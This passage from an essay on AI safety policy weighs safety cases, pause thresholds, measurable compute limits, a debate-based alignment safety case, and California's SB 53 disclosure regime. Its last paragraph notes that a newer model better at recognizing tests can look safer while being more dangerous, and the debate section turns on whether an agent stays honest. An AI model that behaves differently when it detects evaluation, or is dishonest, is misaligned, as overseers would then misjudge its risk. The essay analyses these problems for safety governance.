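The objection shows that developers may be unable to meet the demand for a threshold, but not that a weaker demand would protect people. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that complete safety cases for much more advanced models are not yet possible, but keeps the standard and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. Clear evidence that a mature science of evaluation will take too long should itself lead to a pause.

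This reply is convincing if the reviewers can refuse approval. The project Hastings-Woodhouse describes has no domestic competitor, and a supermajority of its board must approve each step. Westover writes about competing companies, whose auditors may find it very hard to refuse. The two agree about what a missing safety case should mean but disagree, in effect, about whether institutions would act on it.

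Westover's own proposals avoid the need for a safety case. They include barring AI models from AI research for six months after their creation, or limiting computing power for that research to at most 10% of its level at the end of 2026. These are also fixed limits, but on things an inspector can measure. Their connection with harm is indirect, so nobody can calculate how much risk a six-month delay removes. As temporary measures, they may still be better than a precise-looking risk estimate that nobody can check.

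An incomplete safety case can still guide research. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines a case for an AI agent trained through debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge, and identifies the research problems that must be solved to complete it. The case needs four claims: the agent has become good at debate, good debating implies that it is mostly honest, it will stay about as honest during deployment, and the setting can tolerate some errors. Whether the fourth claim holds depends on the use. An error rate of 1% may be harmless if no single answer matters much, but it is far too high if one bad answer could cause a catastrophe.

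People asked to argue that a system is safe may stop looking for reasons to think it isn't. *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases* raises this concern, along with Clymer's view that building a safety case clarifies researchers' thinking. A sensible precaution would be to have an independent team argue that the system is dangerous.

Governments can also collect evidence before they settle on a threshold. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, relies on developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and empowers public bodies to verify what they report. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a response to the dilemma that rules made too early may entrench bad policies, while rules made too late may leave people unprotected. Verified disclosure could supply the measurements needed for a threshold, but a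 system whose risks are accurately described may still not be acceptably safe.

Demanding optimality instead would make the measurement problem worse. Computing an optimum requires a requirement, a model and a set of allowed policies, and nobody can supply all three for a system that writes software, persuades people and does research. Unlike a threshold test, an optimality claim also has to cover every alternative, including designs nobody has thought of. Long's questions apply here too, because a developer must be able to say where the system ends before saying which other systems would have been better.

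A comparison with the best known alternative is more practical than an absolute guarantee. If the same tests overestimate the safety of two models by the same amount, the errors cancel, and the difference between the scores is more reliable than either score. But the errors may not be equal. A newer model that is better at recognizing tests can look safer than the older one while being more dangerous.
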